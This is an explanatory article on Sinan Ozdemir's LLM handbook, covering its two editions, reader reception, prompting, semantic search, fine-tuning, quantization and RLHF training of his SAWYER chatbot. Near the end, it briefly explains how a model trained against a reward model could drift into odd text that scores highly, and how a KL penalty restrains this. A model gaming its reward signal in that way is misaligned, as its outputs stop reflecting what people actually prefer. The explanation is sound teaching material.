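# Sinan Ozdemir's "Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models": contents, editions and reception

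## The book, its two editions and its reception

*Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* is a programming handbook by Sinan Ozdemir, an entrepreneur and former university lecturer. Addison-Wesley, an imprint of Pearson, published the first edition in September 2023 and an enlarged second edition a year later. The book covers the engineering side of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It explains how to write instructions for them, connect them to a collection of documents, train them further, run them cheaply and measure how well they work. Most chapters include working Python code for projects ranging from a search engine to a chatbot that Ozdemir trains himself.

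In the preface to *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models*, available in InformIT's free sample, Ozdemir addresses anyone who is curious about LLMs but says that some experience with Python and machine learning will help a great deal. Jared Lander, the series editor, recommends the book in his foreword to both programmers and non-programmers. The subscription library O'Reilly lists the 2023 edition as "Intermediate to advanced", and the contents support that rating. A non-programmer could follow the early chapter on prompting, but the later chapters, in which Ozdemir joins several neural networks into one and writes the training loop, require knowledge of Python and some experience with machine learning.

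Ozdemir has a bachelor's and a master's degree in pure mathematics from Johns Hopkins University, where he also lectured. He then moved to San Francisco and founded Kylie.ai, a startup that combined chatbots with software for automating office routines. Another company later bought it. When the second edition came out, he was chief technology officer of LoopGenius, a startup that automates advertising. Coursera's profile *Sinan Ozdemir* credits him with a patent on an autonomous AI agent system.

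### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that makes predictions about text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks.

Ozdemir divides large language models into writers and readers, a distinction he explained in *Building Agents 101*, a 2026 episode of the SuperDataScience podcast. The writers are autoregressive models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it and so can produce text one token at a time. The readers are autoencoding models, such as Google's BERT, which learn to fill in a blank anywhere in a passage using the words on both sides. BERT can't hold a conversation, but it has only about a hundred million parameters and, according to Ozdemir, sorts texts into categories almost as well as GPT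 models thousands of times larger. Ozdemir uses the term "LLM" for both kinds, though many people now reserve it for the writers.

Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage in making a model. Developers run a huge body of general text through the network, compare each prediction with the actual token, and adjust the parameters to make that token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Ozdemir illustrates this difference in Chapter 3 with OpenAI's GPT-3. The original 2020 version tries to "complete the thought" and gives out misinformation freely. InstructGPT, a January 2022 version trained to follow instructions, gives shorter and more accurate answers.

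Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as telling favourable app reviews from unfavourable ones. It needs data and computing time, and it produces a different model. A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model to ask it to do something. Changing the prompt affects the answer without changing the model's parameters, so a programmer can try ten prompts in an afternoon.

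How much of this a programmer can do depends on who holds the parameters. A closed model such as GPT-4 runs only through its owner's service. The owner can update it at any time, and Ozdemir warns that an update may make the model worse at a task it previously did well. An open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3 comes as files that anyone can download, run and train further. Ozdemir usually calls these models "open-source", although companies that publish a model's parameters often withhold its training data. He seems relaxed about the label. When Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience's *Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), said he would rather call such companies "weight providers" than open-source providers, Ozdemir replied, "I like that."

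### From nine chapters to twelve

Pearson dates Ozdemir's first edition (2023) to 20 September 2023 and his second edition (2024) to 26 September 2024. The first has 288 pages and nine chapters. The second has 384 pages and twelve chapters, by the publisher's description of the new edition, which carries a 2025 copyright. The subtitle changed too. In 2023 it offered best practices "for Using ChatGPT and Other LLMs"; a year later the list ran to ChatGPT, embeddings, fine-tuning and multimodal AI, meaning models that handle images as well as text. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.)

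| Subject | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of LLMs | Chapter 1 | Chapter 1 |
| Semantic search | Chapter 2 | Chapter 2 |
| First steps with prompts | Chapter 3, with a question-answering bot | Chapter 3, without the bot |
| Retrieval-augmented generation and agents | No chapter | Chapter 4 |
| Fine-tuning, mainly through OpenAI | Chapter 4, on Amazon reviews | Chapter 5, on app reviews |
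| Advanced prompting | Chapter 5 | Chapter 6, with a mathematics case study |
| Custom embeddings and a recommendation engine | Chapter 6 | Chapter 7 |
| Alignment | No chapter | Chapter 8 |
| Combining models; reinforcement learning | Chapter 7 | Chapter 9 |
| Fine-tuning open models | Chapter 8 | Chapter 10 |
| Running models in production | Chapter 9 | Chapter 11 |
| Evaluation | No chapter | Chapter 12 |

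Without the front matter and appendices, the text grew from about 225 pages to about 329, and the three new chapters account for roughly 80 of the extra hundred pages. Chapter 4 contains two projects. One is a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The other is an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web search and choose when to use them. Chapter 8, "AI Alignment: First Principles", covers how developers make models behave as people expect. Ozdemir put it in the middle of the book, in the part titled "Getting the Most Out of LLMs", whereas technical books tend to cover ethics at the end. Chapter 12 is about evaluation.

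The case studies that Ozdemir replaced relied heavily on OpenAI's products as of 2023. Chapter 3 of the first edition ended with a question-answering bot that used ChatGPT. The second edition replaces it with a GPT-4 RAG chatbot in the new Chapter 4 and includes a section on testing the chatbot. In the fine-tuning chapter, a project that sorted Amazon reviews into categories was replaced by one that predicts the sentiment of app reviews and compares OpenAI's models with BERT.

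The chapter on advanced prompting changed most. In the first edition, it had separate sections on chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step), few-shot learning (putting worked examples in the prompt) and testing prompts. The second edition introduces chain-of-thought prompting earlier, in Chapter 3, and then tests it and few-shot learning on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, under the heading "How Good at Math Is AI?" The advanced prompting chapter is slightly shorter than it was, although most of the book grew.

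The chatbot that Ozdemir trains from a base model is still called SAWYER but now starts from Llama 3; he told Krohn in 2024 that an earlier version of the case study had used GPT-2. Five other projects keep their old headings: the recommendation engine, a system that answers questions about pictures, a reinforcement-learning exercise, a BERT model that assigns genres to anime, and a GPT-2 model that turns English into the typesetting language LaTeX. BERT and GPT-2 were already old in 2023, but they are small enough to train on modest hardware, which is probably why Ozdemir kept them.

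The appendices grew less. O'Reilly's contents lists show 21 glossary entries and six "application archetypes", short recipes for common kinds of project, in the first edition, and 26 entries and eight archetypes in the second. The two new archetypes cover agents and visual question-answering. "Alignment" appears twice in the new glossary, once in its old place and once at the end.

Some chapter references in the second edition are also wrong. In Chapter 3, Ozdemir twice sends readers to Chapter 5 for output validation, the practice of checking a model's answer before anyone sees it. That topic was in Chapter 5 of the first edition but is now in Chapter 6. He also says that fine-tuning begins in Chapter 4, when it begins in Chapter 5. Yet the chapter's last page correctly says that the RAG chatbot comes next, so he or an editor updated that sentence and missed the one beside it. Readers can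 easily find the right page, but the errors suggest that more effort went into new chapters than into carefully rereading the old ones.

### Endorsements

Four people recommend the book in its opening pages. Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, commends the balance between open and closed models. Pete Huang, author of *The Neuron*, calls the book "refreshing and inspiring". Pedro Marcelino, a machine learning engineer who runs the company overfit.study, writes the longest recommendation and praises the clear explanations and the code provided. Shelia Gulati, managing director of the venture capital firm Tola Capital, likes how Ozdemir breaks down complex topics.

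Publishers choose such blurbs and print only favorable ones. Two of these are even weaker evidence of the book's quality. Gulati is recommending a book by an adviser to her own firm, Tola Capital. Marcelino's blurb already accompanied the first edition, as the listing in Abbey's *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* shows, so it is not evidence about the three chapters added later.

In his foreword, Lander calls the book one of the best resources on LLMs and praises the Python code as approachable, but he edits the series. He mentions prompting, embeddings, vector databases (which look up texts by their embeddings) and the trade-off between open and commercial models. He doesn't mention RAG, agents, alignment or evaluation, the subjects of the new chapters.

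Krohn has been the book's most persistent public advocate. He introduced it on his podcast as "bestselling" in 2024 and again in 2025, both times without a sales figure. In the acknowledgments, Ozdemir thanks Krohn for recommending him for the book and for his continued support. Krohn also writes for Pearson, and the business tie has since become closer. In *Introducing the First Book in My A.I. Signature Series*, Krohn (2025) announced that the first title in the series he edits for Pearson would be by Ozdemir. The podcast interviews are useful for what Ozdemir says in them, but they carry little weight as reviews.

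### Readers

No independent professional review of either edition seems to have appeared, and reader ratings are few. In April 2026 the first edition had 15 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.60 out of 5, and three reviews. In June 2026 the second edition had four ratings there, one of four stars, two of three and one of two, none with a written review. These average 3.0, but one more high rating would raise that considerably. A website that tracks e-book bundles gave the second edition 3.7 from 47 ratings in January 2026, but it does not name their source, so the larger number of ratings carries less weight than it might.

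Written comments are generally warmer and more informative. The online shop Desertcart reproduces a set for each edition, without dates or consistent star counts. On its page for the first edition, one programmer is glad that Ozdemir skips gimmicky prompting tricks and gets to what a developer needs. A solution architect values how he turns theory into worked examples, and another reader compares the book to having a mentor at hand.

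The complaints concern the code, the printing and the depth. One reader found the code repository incomplete and promised a fifth star once Ozdemir fixed it. Another gave the book one star solely because of its print quality, complaining that figures that depended on colour were grey and pixelated and that facing pages had type of different sizes. A third said that the book opens well but "fails to deepen" its general concepts, found the writing unclear in places, and gave up before the end. The third reader's criticism is the most serious because better printing would not fix the problem.

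Comments on the shop's page for the second edition are nearly all favourable. One reader cautions that the book may not suit experts or people who want PhD-level material, and another reports that the new edition addresses many of the first edition's problems. These comments are clearly not a fresh sample of opinion, because they overlap with those on the first edition's page. The second reader's comment opens with almost the same sentences as one about the first edition, under the same masked name, and two more of the eight masked names appear on both pages. Matching initials alone do not prove that the commenters are the same people.

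The complaint about missing code is the easiest to check against what came later. By May 2025, Ozdemir's public GitHub repository for the book had notebooks, files that mix code with explanation, for all twelve chapters except the overview and the alignment chapter. He had moved the first edition's code to a separate branch and rerun the mathematics case study on newer models from DeepSeek and Meta. The repository had 277 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and 160 forks, which are copies users make to work on. Those are respectable numbers for a textbook, and a fair number of the people who made forks probably meant to use the code.

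A German translation, *Praxiseinstieg Large Language Models*, appears in the catalogue of the e-book service Mofibo, with a subtitle that matches the first edition's. Coursera offers a set of online courses, also called *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, with many of the same projects as the book. In December 2025 one learner, who already worked in AI, called it a perfect overview. This overlap makes the courses better evidence of Pearson's marketing than of teachers elsewhere adopting the book.

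### What came after

Ozdemir planned a third edition. In SuperDataScience's *LLM Benchmarks Are Lying to You (And What to Do Instead)*, a July 2025 podcast episode, he said it would come out that year with newer models, newer tests and the series' first coverage of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The podcast's web page describes it as his latest publication, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The numbering of his books also suggests that it had not come out. In July 2025 the web page listed the third edition as his tenth book and a planned "cookbook" of applications as his eleventh, but by January 2026 Krohn was introducing the cookbook as the tenth.

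The cookbook is *Building Agentic AI*, which Krohn announced for 23 November 2025. Ozdemir had described it as a book for people who had already read the *Quick Start Guide*. Its 320 pages contain seventeen numbered case studies, according to the contents list in InformIT's *Building Agentic AI* (2026), including ones on agents that must comply with a company's policies and a model that operates a computer. Krohn said in January 2026 that it had about 4.7 stars on Amazon after several dozen reviews. That is higher than either edition of the *Quick Start Guide* is rated on Goodreads, though the two sites have different reviewers.

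Ozdemir has long argued that an introduction to LLMs need not become outdated quickly. In 2025 he called the *Quick Start Guide* "pretty much evergreen", saying that models change while the tasks and the ways of testing them stay the same. Five projects kept their names in the second edition, which gives his view some support. But that edition went to press before reasoning models arrived, and his account of them is in Chapter 7 of *Building Agentic AI*.

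## Prompting, search, fine-tuning and deployment

The book covers the steps from writing a first prompt to running a product, starting in Chapter 3, which InformIT includes in its free sample. Ozdemir's first rule there is "just ask", because a model trained to follow instructions mainly needs a clear and direct request. For example, a programmer who wants to fix a sentence's grammar can write "Correct the grammar of this sentence" and supply the sentence.

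For translation, Ozdemir adds some structure to the prompt. It opens with the instruction "Translate from English to Turkish." Below that are the label "English:" and the phrase to translate. The last line is the label "Turkish:" with nothing after it, not even a space. The instruction goes first because a GPT model processes each token using the tokens before it. The bare label works because the model continues text, and the most likely continuation is the translation. Ozdemir doesn't explain the ban on a final space, but most models' tokens include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends in a space ends in a way that was rare in training.

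When a model can't tell from an instruction alone what the programmer wants, such as a particular style for LinkedIn posts, Ozdemir turns to few-shot learning. This means putting examples in the prompt to give the model a pattern to continue. In his illustration, a GPT model has to decide whether a review is subjective, and it replies as he wants only when the prompt includes a few labelled reviews.

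Examples also help with format. A program that passes answers to another program needs them in a predictable form, such as JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. When Ozdemir asked GPT for a Turkish translation in JSON, the JSON was valid but the labels were in Turkish too, which would break any code that looked for English ones. Adding one example to the prompt fixed this. Such examples matter less now with OpenAI's models, because since August 2024 programmers have been able to supply a formal description of the fields, which the answer must match.

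For problems with several steps, Ozdemir recommends chain-of-thought prompting. His example is a multiple-choice arithmetic question that a model gets wrong when it answers at once and right when the prompt ends with "Reason through step by step". Writing out the steps helps because each intermediate result becomes text that the model can use in the next step. But a single question is weak evidence, and according to the caption, the wrong answer came from DaVinci, an older OpenAI model, and the right one from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The caption may be left over from the first edition, but if it is right, the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ozdemir does advise readers to try prompts by hand first and then test them on larger batches, as he does with the MathQA questions in Chapter 6.

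### One prompt, several models

A prompt that works on one model may fail on another because their developers trained them differently. GPT-J, an open model without instruction training, does badly with a direct request but can continue a set of examples. Google's FLAN-T5, which was trained on instructions, can respond to a direct request, though it had trouble classifying reviews as subjective or not. Smaller differences between models also matter. An OpenAI model translated into Turkish from a bare request, while a Cohere model needed a more structured prompt.

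Chat models such as GPT-4 take a system prompt, which sets general rules for the conversation, followed by messages from the user and the assistant. The software joins these into one text before the model processes them, so labels and examples still work. Ozdemir compares writing a good prompt to writing guidelines for people who label data. If a person could reasonably give several different answers to a prompt, it is probably too vague for a model.

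Newer models have made some of this advice less necessary, especially the instruction to reason step by step. Ozdemir already notes in Chapter 3 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work through the arithmetic question without being told to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found that reasoning models gained little or no accuracy from the instruction and took longer to answer.

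Ozdemir's 2025 reruns of the mathematics case study give more support to prompting. In the book's GitHub repository he comments that prompting "still seems to matter" for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Step-by-step prompts worked well for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is not a reasoning model, but examples helped less. He bases these one-line comments on one set of questions. Examples are probably still worth including when they give the model information it lacks, such as a company's house style, but less so when they only show how to do school mathematics.

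### Searching by meaning

In Chapter 2, Ozdemir builds a search engine that can find a relevant passage even when it shares no words with the query. He calls the task asymmetric because it involves matching a short query to a much longer document.

The program first splits the documents into chunks. Ozdemir tries several methods, including cutting a textbook into pieces of fixed maximum length, with or without an overlap, and cutting at natural breaks in the text. An overlap reduces the risk of separating a sentence from the one that explains it. Chunk size matters because each chunk gets a single embedding, as the newsletter writer Dasey explains in *Searching for Meaning (1 of 2)*. A long chunk that covers five subjects therefore gets an embedding that represents none of them well.

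Next, an embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, and the program stores the results in a vector database. When a query arrives, the same model embeds it, and the database looks for the chunks whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (3, 4) and one chunk is (4, 3). The top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second chunk at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6, so the first ranks higher. Doubling the first chunk's numbers to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96,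 since only the direction counts.

The program can return the best chunks immediately or first pass them through a re-ranker, a second model that processes the query and a document together and scores how well they match. A re-ranker can pick up details that separately computed embeddings miss, but it has to run again for every document, so programs use it only on a short list, usually of 10 to 50 candidates.

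The RAG chatbot in Chapter 4 adds GPT-4, which writes an answer from the retrieved text. A wrong answer can come from either the retriever or the generator, so Ozdemir evaluates them separately. The chapter's agent is less rigid. It writes a thought, chooses a tool, receives the result and then responds.

### A test of re-ranking

Ozdemir (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, advises developers to build their own test sets, because these reveal more about a particular task than most public benchmarks do. He built one in his July 2024 newsletter for a chatbot about US Social Security. He took just over 100 frequently asked questions and their answers from the Social Security Administration's website, embedded them with an OpenAI model and stored them in Pinecone, a vector database.

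GPT-4 wrote ten questions for each of about a fifth of the pages: five in English, two in Spanish, two in Chinese and one in French. Ozdemir told it to make them confusing but fair. The program then retrieved ten documents for each of the 220 questions, and the one the question was based on ranked first 84% of the time. Adding a re-ranker from either Cohere or Pongo, a small startup, raised the figure to about 90% and took about five extra lines of code.

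That is roughly 13 more questions with the right document on top. A developer could then pass fewer documents to the answering model, which saves money. But both re-rankers more than doubled the test's running time, and neither could recover a document missing from the first ten.

Ozdemir acknowledges some of the test's weaknesses. He couldn't read the non-English questions, so he took them "with a grain of salt". GPT-4 could also see the answer when it wrote each question, so the wording may be closer to the document's than a pensioner's would be. Cohere did better in the other three languages and Pongo in English, but the French comparison rests on only about 22 questions. The results are a good reason to try a re-ranker, but they aren't strong enough to choose between Cohere and Pongo.

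### Small models and large ones

Chapter 5 turns from prompting and retrieval, which leave the model unchanged, to fine-tuning. Its example uses 288,065 reviews of Android apps, and the models' task is to predict each reviewer's star rating. Ozdemir switched to these reviews in November 2023 after Amazon withdrew the dataset used in the first edition's example. He split them into training, validation and test sets.

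Ozdemir first compared two closed OpenAI models, Babbage and the much larger GPT-3.5. He trained Babbage once for a single pass through the examples and once for four, and GPT-3.5 for a single pass, with and without a system prompt. GPT-3.5 was only about 3% more accurate, and the gap stayed about as small when he counted near misses as correct or reduced the stars to "good" and "bad". GPT-3.5 cost up to 75 times as much to fine-tune and up to 26 times as much to run. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also sometimes gave answers that were not on the rating scale.

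The book then brings in DistilBERT, a small open model with about 70 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. With the same training data, it roughly matched the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and was nearly twice as fast. In his July 2024 newsletter, Ozdemir writes that DistilBERT was "beating" ChatGPT, but in the caption under the chart he describes their performance as similar. He also writes that GPT-3.5 is 2,500 times bigger, which assumes it has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI published that number for GPT-3 but never gave one for GPT-3.5.

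The result is still useful, and it is easy to explain. A model that only has to choose among five ratings doesn't need most of what GPT-3.5 can do, and a small model can learn the task from hundreds of thousands of labelled reviews. DistilBERT with five outputs also can't produce an answer outside the scale. A developer with a narrow, stable task and plenty of labelled examples should try a small model first.

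The evidence favours small models over large ones more clearly than it favours open models over closed ones, because Babbage, which is closed, also did nearly as well as GPT-3.5. DistilBERT, the open model, gives the developer more control. It can run on an ordinary computer, which keeps the reviews private and avoids a charge for every request.

One dataset isn't enough to establish how far this extends. Star ratings are noisy, since people write "great app" and give three stars, and that noise limits every model's score and makes good and mediocre models look alike. Results on short reviews are also weak evidence of how models would handle long contracts or medical notes. With only fifty labelled examples, or with categories that change every month, a large model with a good prompt might well do better. The speed comparison depends on the hardware and the delay in reaching OpenAI's servers.

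Chapter 7 gives a second example, a recommendation engine for anime. Ozdemir fine-tunes small open embedding models on users' ratings so that titles liked by the same people get similar embeddings. According to the preface, the engine outperforms OpenAI's models. But the OpenAI embedding model used as a baseline was not fine-tuned on these ratings, so the comparison mainly shows the value of fine-tuning on the right data.

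### Running a model

Closed and open models need different preparation for real users, and Chapter 11 covers both, according to its preview, O'Reilly's *Moving LLMs into Production*. With a closed model, the developer mostly has to protect the access key and forecast the bill. In the newsletter, Ozdemir advises developers to estimate costs early and often, and to consider putting several items in one prompt. The cost of a closed model depends on the number of tokens, while the cost of an open one depends on how long the developer rents or runs the machine, busy or idle, so heavy and steady use favours the open model.

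Memory is often the first obstacle to using an open model. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 4 gigabytes, which many gaming graphics cards can hold. The program also needs some memory for its calculations.

Quantization makes this reduction by rounding each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels, the most that four bits can represent. Ozdemir uses a method called NF4, which places the levels closer together near zero, where most parameters lie. The rounded model differs slightly from the one its developers trained.

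Ozdemir tested this in May 2024 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using 163 multiple-choice questions about virology from the benchmark MMLU. He first compared the tokens that each version rated most likely to come next. He measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. The index was about 75–80%, both for the top token alone and for the top 20. In lists of ten, the two versions therefore shared between eight and nine tokens. Their top tokens differed on a fifth to a quarter of the questions, though two different first words can still lead to the same answer.

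The quantized model used far less memory and produced more words per minute, but was slightly less accurate. With 163 questions, one percentage point is fewer than two questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Ozdemir suggests fine-tuning on top of the quantized model to remedy the loss.

The speed gain may also be overstated. Ozdemir's published code doesn't set a precision for the full model, and at the time the software library he used loaded models at 32 bits by default. If he ran the test that way, the full model needed 32 gigabytes and computed more slowly than the usual 16-bit version would have. A developer who already runs a model at 16 bits should expect a smaller speed gain, and perhaps none.

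Distillation instead saves memory by producing a smaller model. A large "teacher" processes the training examples, and a small "student" learns to reproduce its probabilities as well as the correct answers. The probabilities contain more information than the labels. For example, the teacher might give an anime labelled "comedy" a 60% chance of being a comedy and a 30% chance of being a romance. Ozdemir distils his own genre classifier this way in Chapter 11, and DistilBERT is a distilled BERT. He also promises to cover pruning, the removal of less useful parameters, but neither the contents list nor the index has an entry for it.

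### When the owner changes the model

In the Chapter 4 section "The Ever-Shifting Performance of Closed-Source AI", Ozdemir supports his warning about updates with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, he cites the study's finding that GPT-4's accuracy on "a math benchmark" fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

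Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether particular numbers were prime, a narrower task than that description suggests. In the first version of the study, every number was prime, and accuracy fell from about 98% with the March model to about 2% with the June model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a critique within days. They tried numbers that were not prime and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "not prime". In their view, neither model could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

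Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the study's programming test, which found a steep drop in the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

The March model's 84% and the June model's 51% come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were prime. This answers part of the criticism, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, close to the June model's score but far below the March model's. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June model often skipping the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months, so the study does not show a general decline.

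Ozdemir goes too far when he adds that the benchmark scores OpenAI reported in March were not accurate. A change in June doesn't affect the accuracy of scores for the model OpenAI tested in March, and OpenAI's published benchmarks did not include identifying prime numbers.

His practical warning is better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can disrupt a product as badly as a loss of ability, because developers build their prompts and code around the old behaviour. A few formatting marks can break a program that runs the model's code directly. Developers can reduce the risk by rerunning their tests after every update and by choosing a dated version of a model where the owner offers one. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4, which allowed Chen and colleagues to compare the March and June versions, but it also decided when to retire them. A developer who has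 downloaded Llama 3 can keep using the same file indefinitely.

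## What the book means by alignment and how it trains for it

Chapter 8 covers alignment, which includes training a chatbot for qualities people want, such as tact or neutrality, that have no single right answer as a review's star rating does. In the chapter's opening, available as O'Reilly's *AI Alignment*, Ozdemir admits that the word has no strict technical definition and doesn't refer to an algorithm that a programmer can simply implement. He uses it for any process meant to make an AI behave in line with its user's expectations, a definition he acknowledges is broad.

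This definition doesn't settle who judges the result. In Chapter 3, included in InformIT's sample, Ozdemir says an aligned model responds as the user expected, "at least according to the people in charge of aligning the LLM". Those people and the user may disagree. In the same chapter, he gets GPT-3 to play a shop attendant who is rude or hostile to vegans. The replies are what the prompt writer wanted, but probably not what OpenAI or a customer would want. Ozdemir raises the question in the first main heading of Chapter 8, "Aligned to Whom and to What End?"

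### Four kinds and three pillars

Ozdemir divides alignment into four kinds: instructional, behaviour, style and value. Instructional alignment makes a model answer a question instead of just continuing the text. Raw Llama 2 lacks it, so when Ozdemir asked it a question for *LLMs Aligned! But to what end?*, an article in his newsletter AI Office Hours, it seemed to start writing a multiple-choice test.

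Behaviour alignment concerns what a model should and shouldn't do when answering. An airline's chatbot, for example, might explain baggage rules but decline to give medical advice. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Aligning Large Language Models, with Sinan Ozdemir* (2024), Ozdemir says that OpenAI tends to combine the two kinds of alignment, adding "helpful and not harmful" to the ability to answer. He treats them as separate, with good reason, because a model that follows every instruction will also follow harmful ones.

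Ozdemir's example of style is Grok, the chatbot on X, which had a "fun mode" as well as a regular mode. The two modes were meant to differ in tone but not in facts. He points out that a developer who wants to test for fun must first decide what counts as fun.

For value alignment, the book's index lists *The Ghost in the Machine Has an American Accent*, a 2022 study by Rebecca Johnson and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 texts from several countries and found that its output shifted some of the texts' values towards views dominant in the United States. The index also has an entry for value pluralism, the idea that people can reasonably hold conflicting values. Users in Australia and Texas may expect different answers about gun control, and a developer can't use "the user's expectations" to choose between them.

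Ozdemir then names data, training and evaluation as the three "pillars" of alignment. The data include records of which answers people prefer and examples written to convey chosen values. Training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the index also lists prompting under it. Evaluation takes up about 12 of the chapter's 32 pages and training only about two, partly because the full training projects come in Chapters 9 and 10.

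The emphasis on evaluation matches Ozdemir's advice on the podcast. Krohn suggested that developers could choose an open-weight model from a company such as Meta that had put a lot of effort into alignment. "How do you quantify that?" Ozdemir asked. He advises developers to decide what they are aligning a model to, find a way to measure it, build a dataset for the purpose and keep testing over time.

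### Teaching SAWYER to answer

SAWYER is the book's fullest example of alignment training. Ozdemir built a version on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for his March 2024 newsletter, between the GPT-2 and Llama 3 versions. He starts from a raw pre-trained model, so readers can see what each stage of training adds.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but the text now consists of example conversations with questions and good answers. Ozdemir calculates the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the answers, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate their questions. If a question has 40 tokens and its answer has 60, the model processes all 100, but only its predictions of the last 60 affect its parameters.

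Training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model would require far more memory than running it. With Adam, a common training method, each parameter might take 2 bytes, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) another 2, and two running averages together 8 more. That comes to 96 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, avoid most of this cost. The programmer freezes each large matrix of parameters, W, and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

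W_new = W + B × A

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% as many. Only these need gradients and running averages. Ozdemir also uses QLoRA, which stores the frozen matrices at 4 bits per parameter. He trained the Llama 2 version of SAWYER on a single graphics processor in Google's Colab service.

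The Llama 3 adapter that Ozdemir uploaded to Hugging Face as *profoz/sawyer-llama-3* is 2.32 gigabytes, about a seventh of the full model's size at 16 bits, so he probably used a rank much higher than 16 or saved some complete layers with the adapter.

### Turning preferences into a score

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers but doesn't directly teach it which of two acceptable answers people prefer. For that, Ozdemir trains a reward model, which gives a single score to a conversation and its reply. He starts from RoBERTa, a reading model related to BERT, and trains it on replies that people preferred or rejected. The file he uploaded to *sawyer-llama-reward* under the username profoz is 499 megabytes, or about 125 million parameters at 4 bytes each, which makes the reward model about sixty times smaller than the chatbot. It can learn to recognise a friendly or complete-sounding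 reply, but it is poorly equipped to check facts.

For each pair of replies, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The two r's are the reward model's scores. The function σ turns their difference into a probability that people would prefer the first reply. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert writes the same probability as the exponential of the first reply's score divided by the sum of both scores' exponentials.

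If the preferred reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred reply's score relative to the rejected one's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* makes explicit. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. Zero has no special meaning under this loss, so the best available reply could score −1, although in the newsletter Ozdemir explains rewards as "positive is good, negative is bad".

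The formula also works for any preference, sensible or not, so what the reward model learns to favour depends entirely on the answer pairs it is trained on. In *Reward Modeling*, mrrostam (2025) applied the formula to 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was in JSON and the rejected one was in ordinary prose.

### Training on the score

Ozdemir calls the third stage "Reinforcement Learning from (Estimated) Human Feedback". The feedback is estimated because a reward model, rather than a person, scores SAWYER's replies during this stage. The program gives SAWYER new prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores of its replies to adjust its parameters. PPO makes replies that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much a single update can change SAWYER.

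Without a further restraint, many small updates could still turn SAWYER into a model that writes odd text with high scores. The program therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this stage:

penalized reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_original)

Here r is the reward model's score, the two p's are the probabilities that the current and original versions of SAWYER give to the reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over many of the current model's replies, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the newsletter, Ozdemir writes that the penalty depends on how far the model has moved from its original "weights", but this formula compares the models' outputs.

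If β is 0.2, a reply that scores 2.0 but has become about 148 times as likely as it was originally gets a penalty of 1.0, because the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Its penalized reward is therefore 1.0. A second reply that scores 1.5 and has become 2.7 times as likely gets a penalty of only 0.2, which leaves 1.3, so training favours it over the first.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) would train SAWYER directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Ozdemir promised to explain at a 2024 workshop why he preferred PPO. DPO was already a popular and simpler alternative, but the book's index has no entry for it.

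### What changed in SAWYER

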